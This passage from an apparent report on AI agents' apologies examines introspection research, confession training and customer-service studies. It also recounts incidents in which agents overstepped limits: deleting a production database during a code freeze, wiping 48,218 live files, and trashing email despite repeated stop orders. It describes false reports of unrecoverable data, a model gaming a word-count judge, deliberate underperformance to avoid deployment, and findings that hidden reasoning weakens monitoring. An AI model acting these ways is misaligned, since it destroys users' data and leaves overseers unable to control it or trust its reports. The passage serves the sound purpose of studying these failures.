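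Despite these results, a model may sometimes be able to report what is going on inside it. When it answers a question about an earlier action, it also has access to the internal activity that the conversation produced. Some trace of the action's cause could survive there and influence the answer. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice in themselves without observing their own behaviour.

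To show that a model has privileged access, researchers have to rule out that it is inferring the answer from clues anyone could use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which a model correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Later work found that this apparent introspection relied on surface clues in the text. A reader could also guess from a rambling, oddly worded paragraph that the temperature was high.

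In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the pattern of internal activity for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. The conversation never mentioned the concept, so the model couldn't have read it there. Models sometimes noticed the insertion and named the concept correctly. Some could also use a record of their earlier intentions to distinguish words they had produced from words Lindsey had added to their responses. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Lindsey concludes that current models have some functional awareness of their internal states.

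Other studies provide more support for self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes one in which models trained to take risks could report this tendency when asked. In another, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model had information about itself that wasn't visible from outside.

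Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such experiments establish introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, they re-examined two kinds. In one, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal states, and simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal states. The models couldn't reliably distinguish this tampering from changes to the input, which suggests that they detected something unusual but could not identify its source.

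The evidence is mixed, and even the more favourable results don't show that an agent can explain why it deleted something. A model could notice an inserted concept, or describe its general tendency to take risks, without being able to identify which of many influences led to one particular command. A company that wants to know how much an agent's explanation adds could give the same log to a different model and ask why the agent acted as it did. If the second model's explanation is just as detailed and convincing, the agent's own version should be given no extra weight.

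### Replit, "panic" and the rollback

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin published the agent's messages on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

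The agent accurately admitted the deletion and the breach of the freeze. It also said that it had panicked after some database queries returned nothing. Lemkin could check the logs for empty query results, but they couldn't show whether the agent had panicked. Panic in a person involves fear and a loss of judgement, and nobody has shown that the agent was in a comparable state. A model trained on human writing could produce "I panicked" without being in such a state, because a person might write the same thing after a similar blunder.

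The agent's false claim about recovery could have done more damage than its talk of panic, which attracted attention. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier version, was impossible because it had destroyed all the versions. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have started again from nothing, and the loss could have become permanent even though the data still existed.

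This error is easy to miss because an agent that has just confessed seems to have no reason to mislead anyone. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the tax accountant, students rated an applicant's honesty more highly after she admitted a mistake than after she denied it. It may be reasonable to judge a person this way, but a model can accurately report the deletions recorded in its log and still be wrong about what backups exist, since the log may not list them. The Replit and PocketOS agents both wrongly said that the damage was beyond repair.

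### An agent that reported the damage unasked

The PocketOS agent confessed only when asked, but an agent that a developer described in September 2026 reported the problem without being asked. The story spread through two TechRadar reports, *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* and the later one by Fadilpašić, and other outlets summarised them. All of this coverage depends on one Reddit post, which has since disappeared. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

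InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the incident. The developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analysed historical stock-options data. He or she had asked the agent to copy the necessary files, test its corrections on the copies and leave the originals alone. The agent completed ten repair tasks without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy it used for testing.

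The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the developer's live files. The agent's script followed them and deleted what it found. It counted 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were live files. The process took 103 seconds.

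The agent then addressed the developer by name, told him to stop and read, and said, "I broke something." The script had already finished, so the message didn't save any of the 48,218 files, but it was useful for other reasons.

The developer might not have noticed the loss immediately. The deletion had also damaged the project's git records, but according to InternetUA, git could still list thousands of file names after losing their contents. Someone who glanced at that list could have thought the project was intact and kept working.

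Carrying on could have made the deleted files harder to recover, because a deleted file's contents often remain on the disk only until new data overwrites them. Reddit users suggested that the developer try recovery software and Windows's shadow copies (automatic snapshots of files). Neither is certain to work, but both are more likely to help someone who stops at once. The developer hadn't kept an up-to-date copy elsewhere, so he had few other options.

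When a deletion can be undone only for a limited time, the data may be recoverable only if the agent reports it early. Suppose the studio's storage company keeps deleted files for 48 hours, as Railway now does, and the agent deletes the wedding photographs at 5 pm on a Friday. If the agent reports it immediately, the studio has two days to recover them. If it keeps quiet and an employee notices at 9 am on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the photographs are gone. The agent's remorse may make no difference to how the employee reacts on Monday, but a plain message on Friday would have saved the photographs.

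Disclosing an error promptly also interrupts the agent. Abdelwahab writes that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going and sometimes make things worse trying to fix the first error. An agent that has just destroyed 48,218 files is poorly suited to improvise the recovery. By telling the developer to stop and read, the agent left the next decision to him.

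None of these benefits requires the agent to feel anything. A program could have provided them by displaying "48,218 files deleted outside the mirror". That would have been more informative than "I broke something", because the developer would have known where to look. A disclosure is useful when it is early and accurate and reaches someone who can act on it.

One case is weak evidence about how often agents report the damage they cause. An agent can disclose only damage it notices, and incidents that neither the agent nor the user notices don't become news stories.

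### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to train models to disclose more reliably. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a confession as a separate report that the model writes after its main answer. The model receives a hidden instruction to list everything the answer should have achieved, including what was only implied, to judge whether the answer achieved it, and to mention any uncertainties.

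During training, the model receives one reward for its answer and another for the honesty of its confession. The confession can't change the answer's reward, so a model that cheats and is still rewarded for its answer keeps that reward and earns another by admitting that it cheated.

This removes a reason to lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, and a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so training favours cheating. Suppose a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time. An honest confession is easier to support, because the model can point to the cheat. If the confession judge accepts honest confessions 90% of the time (an invented figure), and each success is worth one point, the expected rewards for a model that has cheated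 are as follows.

| Training rule | Model admits cheating | Model denies cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Confession doesn't affect the answer's reward | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| An admission cancels the answer's reward | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Under OpenAI's rule, the model gets more reward for honesty than for denial. If an admission cancelled the answer's reward, the model would get slightly more for denial, and training would teach it to hide what it had done.

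OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions or making things up. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because this percentage includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of violations it failed to confess to is higher. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations (4.4/20). If it had broken them in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its violations.

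In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted these false counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Even this judge could verify an admission once the model had pointed out the miscounted sentence.

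Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misbehavior as a failure and less likely to say it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already tended not to accuse itself falsely.

An exception was a test in which the model had been told that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Its confessions in this test seemed to get worse with training. When the researchers read them, they found that the model usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the limit.

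Comparing confessions with the model's visible reasoning supports the same conclusion. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an overseer can read these for problems. Barak and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell that a hint or bias had influenced an answer, and the monitor often did worse with the confession than with the written reasoning. They point out that confessions were meant to report wrongdoing, so the test wasn't entirely fair. Still, the result suggests that confession training helps more with admitting broken rules than with explaining causes.

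Confessions can also miss accidents. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from a model that was confused, either because its instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't realised it had made a mistake. If the PocketOS agent's account is right, it thought it was deleting test data, so even an honest confession written just before the deletion might have contained nothing alarming. Its later confession could mention the loss because the damage was visible by then.

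The method may also become less reliable as models improve. It rests on the assumption that admitting a fault is easier than inventing a story the judge will accept. A more capable model might learn which omissions the judge won't notice, and admit to something trivial as though it were the worst thing it had done. To catch that, the judge would have to check all the original work, which confessions are supposed to make unnecessary. OpenAI calls its results a proof of concept and says the experiments were small.

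As far as anyone has reported, the PocketOS and Replit confessions didn't come from this method. They were ordinary replies to upset users, so we can't use OpenAI's figures to judge how far to trust such messages.

### Less visible reasoning

If an agent writes "this volume belongs to staging, so deleting it is safe" just before a deletion, an investigator can compare that note with its later confession. The agent wrote the note before anything had gone wrong or anyone was angry, so neither could have influenced it, as they could a later explanation. The note still doesn't prove why the agent deleted the volume, since models can leave influences out of their reasoning too.

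Such notes may become less common. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

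One of these properties is the need to write out reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any intermediate steps. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes.

Deciding to delete a volume probably takes much less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model that can solve such problems silently could make that decision without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that its trained confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning, which is encouraging for reports of broken rules. But investigators who wanted to know why the agent acted would have only its later explanation, with no written reasoning to compare it with.

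## Repairing the damage and keeping the promise not to repeat it

Even a fully accurate confession can leave the couple without their wedding photographs. They would also want the studio to put things right and stop it from happening to anyone else. Repair means undoing the harm or compensating for it, for example by recovering the photographs or paying for a new session. Reform means making a repeat less likely, for example by changing how the agent clears disk space. Smith lists the two as one item, but they are very different tasks for an AI agent. The agent can sometimes repair damage by itself within seconds, but whether it keeps a promise depends mostly on files and settings that people control.

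### What an agent can repair

With the right tools, an agent can restore a file, take down a post, warn the people affected, or at least stop what it is doing.

An agent can restore a file only if a copy survives and the agent knows it exists. The Replit agent said a rollback was impossible when the data was recoverable. Taking down a post keeps new readers away from it but does nothing about people who have already read or copied it. An apology doesn't guarantee that the post will be taken down. An agent called MJ Rathbun apologised for a blog post attacking a volunteer programmer, but the post stayed online.

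A warning can't undo the harm, but it can prevent more. If the studio's agent sends the couple's home address and honeymoon dates to the wrong customer, nobody can make that customer forget them. But if the couple hear about it that day, they can ask a neighbour to watch the house.

An agent that tries to repair its own mistake may make things worse. According to Tom's Hardware, the coding agent that replied "Sorry, typo" had been trying to undo an error when it mistook the developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

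Somebody has to check an agent's claim that it has repaired the damage, just like any other claim in its confession. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses in agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In other cases, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

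Compensation is harder, because an agent owns nothing. If the studio lets its agent issue refunds and the agent returns the couple's fee, the money is still the studio's. The couple are as well off as if the agent had paid, but they learn nothing about the agent from the refund, because it gave up nothing. Extra work isn't a sacrifice either. An agent that spends all night retouching the surviving pictures loses no free time, and the studio pays for the computing.

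An agent can therefore deliver compensation, but someone else has to provide and authorise it. Without that authority, an offer to make amends may only disappoint the victim a second time. When Copilot offered to "help make things right" over a $130 loss, it had no way to repay the money.

### A backup the agent couldn't reach

A successful recovery may depend very little on the agent, as the case of William Baude's lost lecture notes shows. In early November 2026, Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old notes on constitutional law, and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023. Claude had found one wrong page reference but hadn't corrected it.

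According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agent admitted the deletion before Baude had noticed it. It hadn't tried to repair anything, but asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted it to try. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), a Polish report, translates the agent's message as saying that the files could not be restored, whereas Sina translates it as saying that they had not been restored yet. Sina's version fits better with the question about Dropbox.

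Asking was probably the best thing the agent could have done, because whatever made it delete the wrong files could also have spoiled a recovery. Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it had access to his files, so the cause is still unclear.

Baude got everything back. Cross credits Dropbox's version history, which the agent couldn't reach. An ordinary synchronised copy might not have helped, because Dropbox normally copies deletions as well as additions. But Dropbox also keeps deleted files and earlier versions for a limited time, and deleting a file from the computer doesn't remove them.

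PocketOS had backups too, but the agent's command deleted them along with the data. The studio could avoid this by copying its photographs every night to a service that the agent has no password for. A mistaken deletion would then destroy at most a day's work, whether or not the agent noticed it or felt sorry.

Baude's agent saved him some time by naming the missing files and suggesting where to look. The sentence about its "own carelessness" did not affect whether he could recover them.

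### Where a promise can be stored

When an agent writes "it won't happen again", the promise initially exists only in that conversation, whereas a person's resolution to be more careful stays with them at least for a while. For the promise to affect what the agent does next month, something has to carry it into later sessions or prevent the harmful action.

There are five main places where someone could make the promise true. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software puts in front of every conversation. Another is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any text.

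| Place | What it affects | How long it lasts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The rest of the session | Until the session ends or the software compresses the conversation | User and agent |
| Memory file | Later sessions that load the file | Until someone edits it | Agent, user and operator |
| System prompt | Every session that uses the prompt | Until someone rewrites it | Operator, or the company supplying the tool |
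| Permissions | Every action that needs the restricted access | Until someone restores the access | Operator, and the services the agent connects to |
| Weights | Every agent and chatbot running on that version of the model | Until the developer retrains or replaces it | Developer |

A model can misread or fail to follow an instruction in a conversation, memory file or system prompt. Permissions don't depend on the model reading or following instructions, so if the studio's agent has no permission to delete photographs, a command to delete them fails.

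An agent can usually write only to its conversation and its memory files, which are the weakest places to store a promise. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could also edit their own operating instructions. They ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's files, messages and other tools. An agent with that access can add its promise to its instructions as a rule, but it can also delete the rule later.

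### A change of prompt in the AI Village

In December 2025, a complaint changed how a group of AI agents behaved, mostly because of what their operators did. The AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents computers, email accounts, a group chat and open-ended goals. On Christmas Day, their goal was to do random acts of kindness.

One agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, decided to thank famous programmers. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what it did from the project's published records. It emailed Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike within half an hour and began looking for a fourth recipient. Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, replied publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

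The next day, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the AI Village, announced that staff had added an instruction against unsolicited emails to the agents' prompt and had also messaged the agents to tell them to stop. He reported that the agents were "switching their approach completely".

The staff wrote the rule, chose its scope and put it where every agent would read it. The agents followed it, at least at first. Binksmith's report covers only the first day, and the project often changes its goals, so a later drop in emails might have had a cause other than the rule.

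There is little reason to think the agents would have stopped on their own. Weeks earlier, Claude agents in the village had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most messages contained errors or fabrications, and most of the addresses were made up. Binksmith conceded that the staff should probably have changed the prompt then.

The agents could already carry a plan from one session to the next, but that doesn't mean an agent will revise a bad plan. While writing to Pike, the Claude agent ran out of time in three sessions in a row. Each time it left a note about what remained, and it finished the email in the fourth session. The notes kept it working towards the goal it had been given, but they included nothing about whether Pike wanted the email.

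An apology from the agent would have been awkward in this case because it would have meant sending Pike another unsolicited email from a machine. It was better for the agent to stop and for the people in charge to reply publicly. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, asks sarcastically whether the affair had taught the AI Village anything. The new prompt was at least a more concrete reform than a promise from the agent would have been.

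### Summer Yue's inbox

Two months later, an OpenClaw agent made a promise and recorded it without its operator's help. Summer Yue was both its user and its operator, since the agent ran on her own computer. She is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend.

Yue had been testing the agent on a small practice inbox for weeks, and it had worked well. In February 2026 she tried it on her real email, with the instruction "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

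The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation nears that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue concluded that the summary had left out her instruction to wait. The agent still had the job of tidying the inbox, and it began moving hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive without asking.

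Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. Willison describes a screenshot in which she asks at 6:00 pm what the agent is doing, then sends "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes. The agent carried on, and a comment in its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to her computer and shut down its processes.

Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it. You're right to be upset." The agent acknowledged that it had been wrong to act without showing her a plan or getting her approval. It said it had written a hard rule into its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. It ended, "I'm sorry. It won't happen again."

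This apology is better than most because it states what the agent did, names the rule it broke, accepts blame and reports a specific reform. But "I remember" is doubtful. Yue's question had just restated the instruction, so the agent could have agreed with her without any other record of it. If compaction had removed the instruction, "I violated it" is also misleading, because it suggests that the agent knew the rule and disobeyed.

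The explanation is Yue's, and TechCrunch notes in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what had happened. TechCrunch suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the practice inbox. Conflicting instructions are another possible cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told a commenter she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

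### Would the new rule have survived?

The new rule would probably survive another compaction. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that the agent wrote it in a file called MEMORY.md. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide to the software, explains that OpenClaw loads such files from disk, so they don't depend on a summary of the conversation. Yue's instruction had been lost from the conversation, so storing the new rule in a file was a sensible repair, even if the agent's apology misdescribed the cause.

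Other agent software makes a similar separation. After compaction, Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file from disk, according to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers tools that keep an agent's lasting memory in the system prompt, separate from the conversation history.

Even if the rule survived compaction, it would not be present everywhere. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Memory*, the software loads MEMORY.md only in the user's main private session and never in group conversations. OpenClaw also keeps daily logs, but at the start of a session it reads only today's and yesterday's. If the agent had written the rule in a daily log, a session three days later would have started without it, although the agent could still have found it by searching.

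The agent could also shorten or delete the rule when it next tidies its memory, even though the rule is marked "hard." Yue could check the file, but she would have to remember to.

A more serious problem is that the agent might load the rule and still not follow it. Yue's messages telling it to stop were only minutes old, and it kept deleting. OpenClaw may not have passed them to the model until the task had finished, so the model could not have followed them. If the model did receive them, there is little reason to expect an old line in a file to work better than a direct order in capital letters. The published evidence doesn't show which happened.

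The rule also covers only one kind of instruction. Suppose Yue later approves a plan to clear out old newsletters and adds, "Leave everything from my landlord alone." That exception would exist only in the conversation, so compaction could remove it as it did the original instruction. The agent would have shown a plan and obtained approval, so it could delete the landlord's emails without breaking its new rule. As a partial safeguard, OpenClaw silently reminds the model, shortly before compaction, to save important notes. This works only if the model recognises what is important. If the reminder ran in February, the model apparently either didn't save the instruction to wait or saved it to no effect.

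Yue could have used the same memory file before she started. OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to write down anything they want it to remember, and doing so would have protected her instruction from compaction with no apology needed.

Lasting memory also preserves mistakes. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* warns that repeating a faulty note in a new conversation carries the error forward. This is a particular risk for an agent that apologises for damage it didn't cause, because it may record a pointless rule to prevent that damage and then follow it for months. The same guide recommends recording the reason for a decision with the decision itself. A note such as "Ask before deleting, because the summary lost this instruction on 23 February" would let a later reader check whether the reason still applies.

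### Permissions and retraining

Yue's rule in MEMORY.md, to get approval before acting, would be much stronger if the software enforced it, because it would no longer depend on the model reading and following it. If the agent could read her email but not change it, it could still suggest what to delete, which was all she had asked for. Alternatively, the software could hold every deletion until she pressed a button.

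The difference grows with repeated use. Suppose the studio's agent clears disk space every night, and follows a written rule against deleting photographs 99.9% of the time. If each night is independent, the chance that it gets through a year without breaking the rule is

0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69.

If an agent's rule against deleting photographs works on 99.9% of nights, there is a 31% chance that it will fail at least once within a year, making the promise "it won't happen again" false. The 99.9% figure is invented, and real failures probably cluster on unusual nights, such as when the disk is nearly full. Removing the agent's permission to delete photographs would prevent all of these failures, as long as the agent had no other way to delete them.

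Cross similarly argues that telling an agent not to touch a file is a weaker guarantee than denying it the ability to change the file. The agent that deleted 48,218 live files already had clear instructions to modify only the copy, so repeating them more firmly wouldn't have helped. If the agent had been unable to write to the original folder, the links in the copy would have done no harm.

Permissions have gaps, however. The PocketOS token allowed far more than the company realised. Willison first thought that the AI Village should have taken away the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere. Binksmith also wanted the agents to have email so that they could run a shop or organise an event. A prompt and a permission can each make up for the other's gaps here, since a prompt can be used to forbid an action and a permission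 to limit the damage if the agent takes it anyway.

Only the developer can change the weights, and an apology has no direct effect on them. Any rules Yue's agent writes into its memory won't change how the same model treats anyone else's inbox. Retraining can reach every user, and a small amount of extra training nearly ended Gemma's self-blame, which suggests that it can work well for a narrow habit. But the developer first has to learn about the incident and decide that the behaviour is worth changing. A model that always asked before deleting anything would have suited Yue, but it would frustrate someone who wants temporary files cleared overnight. Some researchers have proposed a learning method that ties a system's apology to a change in its behaviour.

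A promise is therefore most useful when it states what has changed and who changed it. If the agent says "I have added a line to my memory file," Yue knows that she should check the file and that the protection is limited. "I can no longer delete email" would be much more informative, but the agent could truthfully say it only after Yue had removed its access.

### When making amends causes harm

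An agent can also try too hard to put things right. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that published researchers' names without their consent. Someone then used guilt over this breach of privacy to press the agent into ever larger concessions, which went far beyond the original wrong and left uninvolved people unable to get a response. The agent's owner reversed the final concession with a single message.

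Mao and colleagues found that agents that accept false blame can damage correct work. But this agent really had done something wrong, so better detection of false accusations wouldn't have helped it. It lacked a sense of how much it owed. An apology may acknowledge a debt, as Helmreich suggests, but debts have limits. Someone who publishes a person's name without permission should remove it, tell the person where it appeared and ask before publishing it again. The person may still be angry, with good reason, but their anger doesn't entitle them to whatever they ask for next.

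Shapira, Wendler and colleagues conclude that the agent confused making amends with obeying. Developers train models to be helpful and to respond to distress, which is normally what a person wants from an apology. Without a limit, that training gives anyone with a genuine grievance leverage over the agent.

Excessive amends by an agent also hurt the wrong people. Maya's friend bears the loss when the friend gives up a day's pay to make amends, but when an agent gives up its records or stops working, the loss falls on its owner and other users. If the studio's agent tried to atone for losing one couple's wedding photographs by giving up every file it managed, dozens of other couples would lose their photographs too, and the first couple's would still be missing.

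The studio could let its agent take small, reversible steps on its own, such as stopping a deletion or hiding a post until someone reviews it. Larger steps should go to a person who can pay for them and who will also consider the customers who aren't complaining.

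## How AI apologies change customers' satisfaction and users' trust

Most experiments on machine apologies come from customer service and robotics, and most of the failures in them are small, such as a missing dish or a wrong box. Researchers usually measure satisfaction, trust or reliance. Satisfaction is how pleased a customer is with the response to a complaint. In most of these studies, trust is a rating of how honest or capable the system seems. Reliance is what people then do, such as following a robot's directions or letting an agent work unchecked. Reliance can differ from trust. An employee at the photography studio might rate its agent 3 out of 7 for trustworthiness and still check none of its deletions because she is busy.

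### Apologies from chatbots and from employees

Customers tend to be less satisfied with an apology from a chatbot than with one from an employee. *A natural apology is sincere* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports this result from two experiments on symbolic recovery, the marketing term for offering an apology or similar gesture but no money. The researchers attribute the difference to a common belief that chatbots lack emotional skills. Customers found a chatbot's apology less natural, and less natural apologies seemed less sincere. Satisfaction improved when the researchers changed how informative that belief seemed, so the disadvantage can be reduced.

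The kind of loss also matters. *Is a Chatbot More Effective* (2026) reports three experiments with 240, 520 and 995 usable responses from people in China. Participants imagined a service failure, learned that a chatbot or a human had handled their complaint, and rated their forgiveness on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, a hotel either damaged their luggage or treated them badly at check-in. People forgave the damaged luggage about equally whoever handled the complaint (4.39 for a human, 4.32 for a chatbot). They forgave the bad treatment more when a human handled the complaint (4.24 for a human, 3.53 for a chatbot).

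The second experiment suggests a reason. Participants who had felt ignored during a taxi ride rated the human and the chatbot about equally responsive, but rated the human much higher on emotional support (4.86 versus 3.55).

In the third experiment, something went wrong with a takeaway order. The table gives average forgiveness.

| Failure | Chatbot handled the complaint | Human handled the complaint |
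|---|---|---|
| Free item missing | 4.71 | 4.47 |
| Paid item missing | 3.69 | 4.48 |
| Impatient reply from the restaurant | 3.45 | 4.57 |
| Rude reply from the restaurant | 3.29 | 4.12 |

When a human handled the complaint, people forgave a missing paid item as readily as a missing free one, but when a chatbot handled it, forgiveness was a full point lower for the paid item. In the mildest case, forgiveness was slightly higher with the chatbot than with the human, though this difference may be due to chance. The paper reports it as not significant, although the test statistic it gives would normally count as significant in a sample this large.

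Compensation narrows the gap between chatbots and people. *Who did what and when* (Zhu, Zhang and Wu, 2023) found that chatbots handled complaints worse than employees did, and that the gap was larger when they offered apologies than when they offered money. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for service robots. According to a University of Central Florida summary, robots did best when they led the response and offered compensation, while apologies without compensation worked better with a human involved. This makes sense because the value of an apology depends partly on who is apologising, while a refund is worth the same from anyone.

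All of these experiments made clear whether a human or a machine was responding. In *When customers know it's AI*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) hid this at first. They showed 180 people in China and the UK complaints about takeaway meals, each paired with either a restaurant's real reply or one written by a language model. Before participants learned who wrote each reply, 66% of their ratings of the model's apologies expressed satisfaction, compared with 55% for the restaurants' apologies.

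The comparison is biased towards the model because the researchers had prompted it to cover everything that service-recovery theory recommends, including an apology and redress, while the restaurants had written whatever they liked. The model could also offer compensation freely because nobody had to pay it. When a customer complained about old sashimi, the restaurant denied the problem and defended its ingredients, but the model apologised and offered a refund and a free meal. Another customer had vomited after eating. The restaurant referred them to a hotline, while the model offered an investigation, a refund and medical compensation.

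Participants then learned who had written each reply and rated it again. Their ratings of the restaurants' apologies changed significantly, mostly for the better, but those of the model's apologies did not. Hao and colleagues emphasise that customers react badly to simulated empathy once they know its source. For apologies, though, their figures are clearer evidence that disclosure raised ratings of the restaurants' replies than that it lowered ratings of the model's.

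### Why a machine's apology has any effect

Researchers usually use the idea that "computers are social actors" to explain why people respond to a chatbot's apology even when they regard it as a mere program. Harland and colleagues trace this idea to work by Clifford Nass and others in 1994. On this view, people apply their social habits to computers without deciding to and without believing that the computer has a mind. Someone who automatically answers a colleague's "sorry" with "no problem" may also soften towards a chatbot that apologises.

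An apology from a chatbot can appeal to people who don't think it has a mind. In an experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues on what users prefer, participants mostly denied that chatbots have intentions, consciousness or emotions, rating such claims at 2.39 out of 7 on average. Yet they generally preferred an apology with an explanation or some sympathy to a bare "I'm sorry". Participants who credited chatbots with less agency, such as the ability to plan or to tell right from wrong, were more likely to choose sympathetic apologies. Each point lower on the seven-point agency scale raised the odds of choosing one by about 16%.

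Human-like chatbots may benefit more from this habit. *Exploring the mechanism of sustained consumer trust in AI chatbots* (Gu, Zhang and Zeng, 2024) analysed 462 survey responses about chatbots that had failed their users. People who found the chatbot human-like, empathetic and good to interact with reported more trust in it after the failure, while people who felt anxious about AI reported less. The survey didn't compare an apology with no apology. It also can't show that these perceptions caused the trust, because people who already trust a chatbot may describe it more favourably.

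A system's appearance may also affect which explanation people accept. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, Kim and Song (2021) found that human-like agents restored trust better when they blamed themselves, whereas machine-like agents did better when they blamed something external. A designer could use this result to choose the explanation that suits a product's appearance, but that appearance has no bearing on whether the fault was actually internal.

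The social-actor explanation, that people treat computers as they treat each other, accounts for only part of the evidence, because an apology from a chatbot satisfies customers less than the same apology from an employee. Most likely, people respond to a machine's apology out of habit, but their beliefs about machines reduce its effect.

### Which apology users prefer

Ashktorab and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of different apologies from a language model. They recruited 195 people online, set aside 20 as a pilot and excluded 13 for inattention or poor answers, which left 162. Each participant read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice, in which the chatbot made one of three mistakes:

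- It gave the wrong time for a reservation because it had ignored a time-zone difference.
- It suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked problem solving and teamwork. She asked whether it would have said the same to a boy.
- It recommended a research article that did not exist.

Participants then chose between two apologies shown side by side. For the wrong-time mistake, the rote version was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory version added that the chatbot hadn't accounted for the time difference, and the empathic version added that the mix-up might have caused confusion and inconvenience. Each participant compared all three pairs of apologies for each of the three mistakes, making nine choices.

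| Mistake | Order of preference | Clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Between all three |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over both of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Because the researchers made several comparisons for each mistake, they used a stricter test than usual for calling a difference real. None of the differences for the invented article passed that test, so the order in that row could easily be chance.

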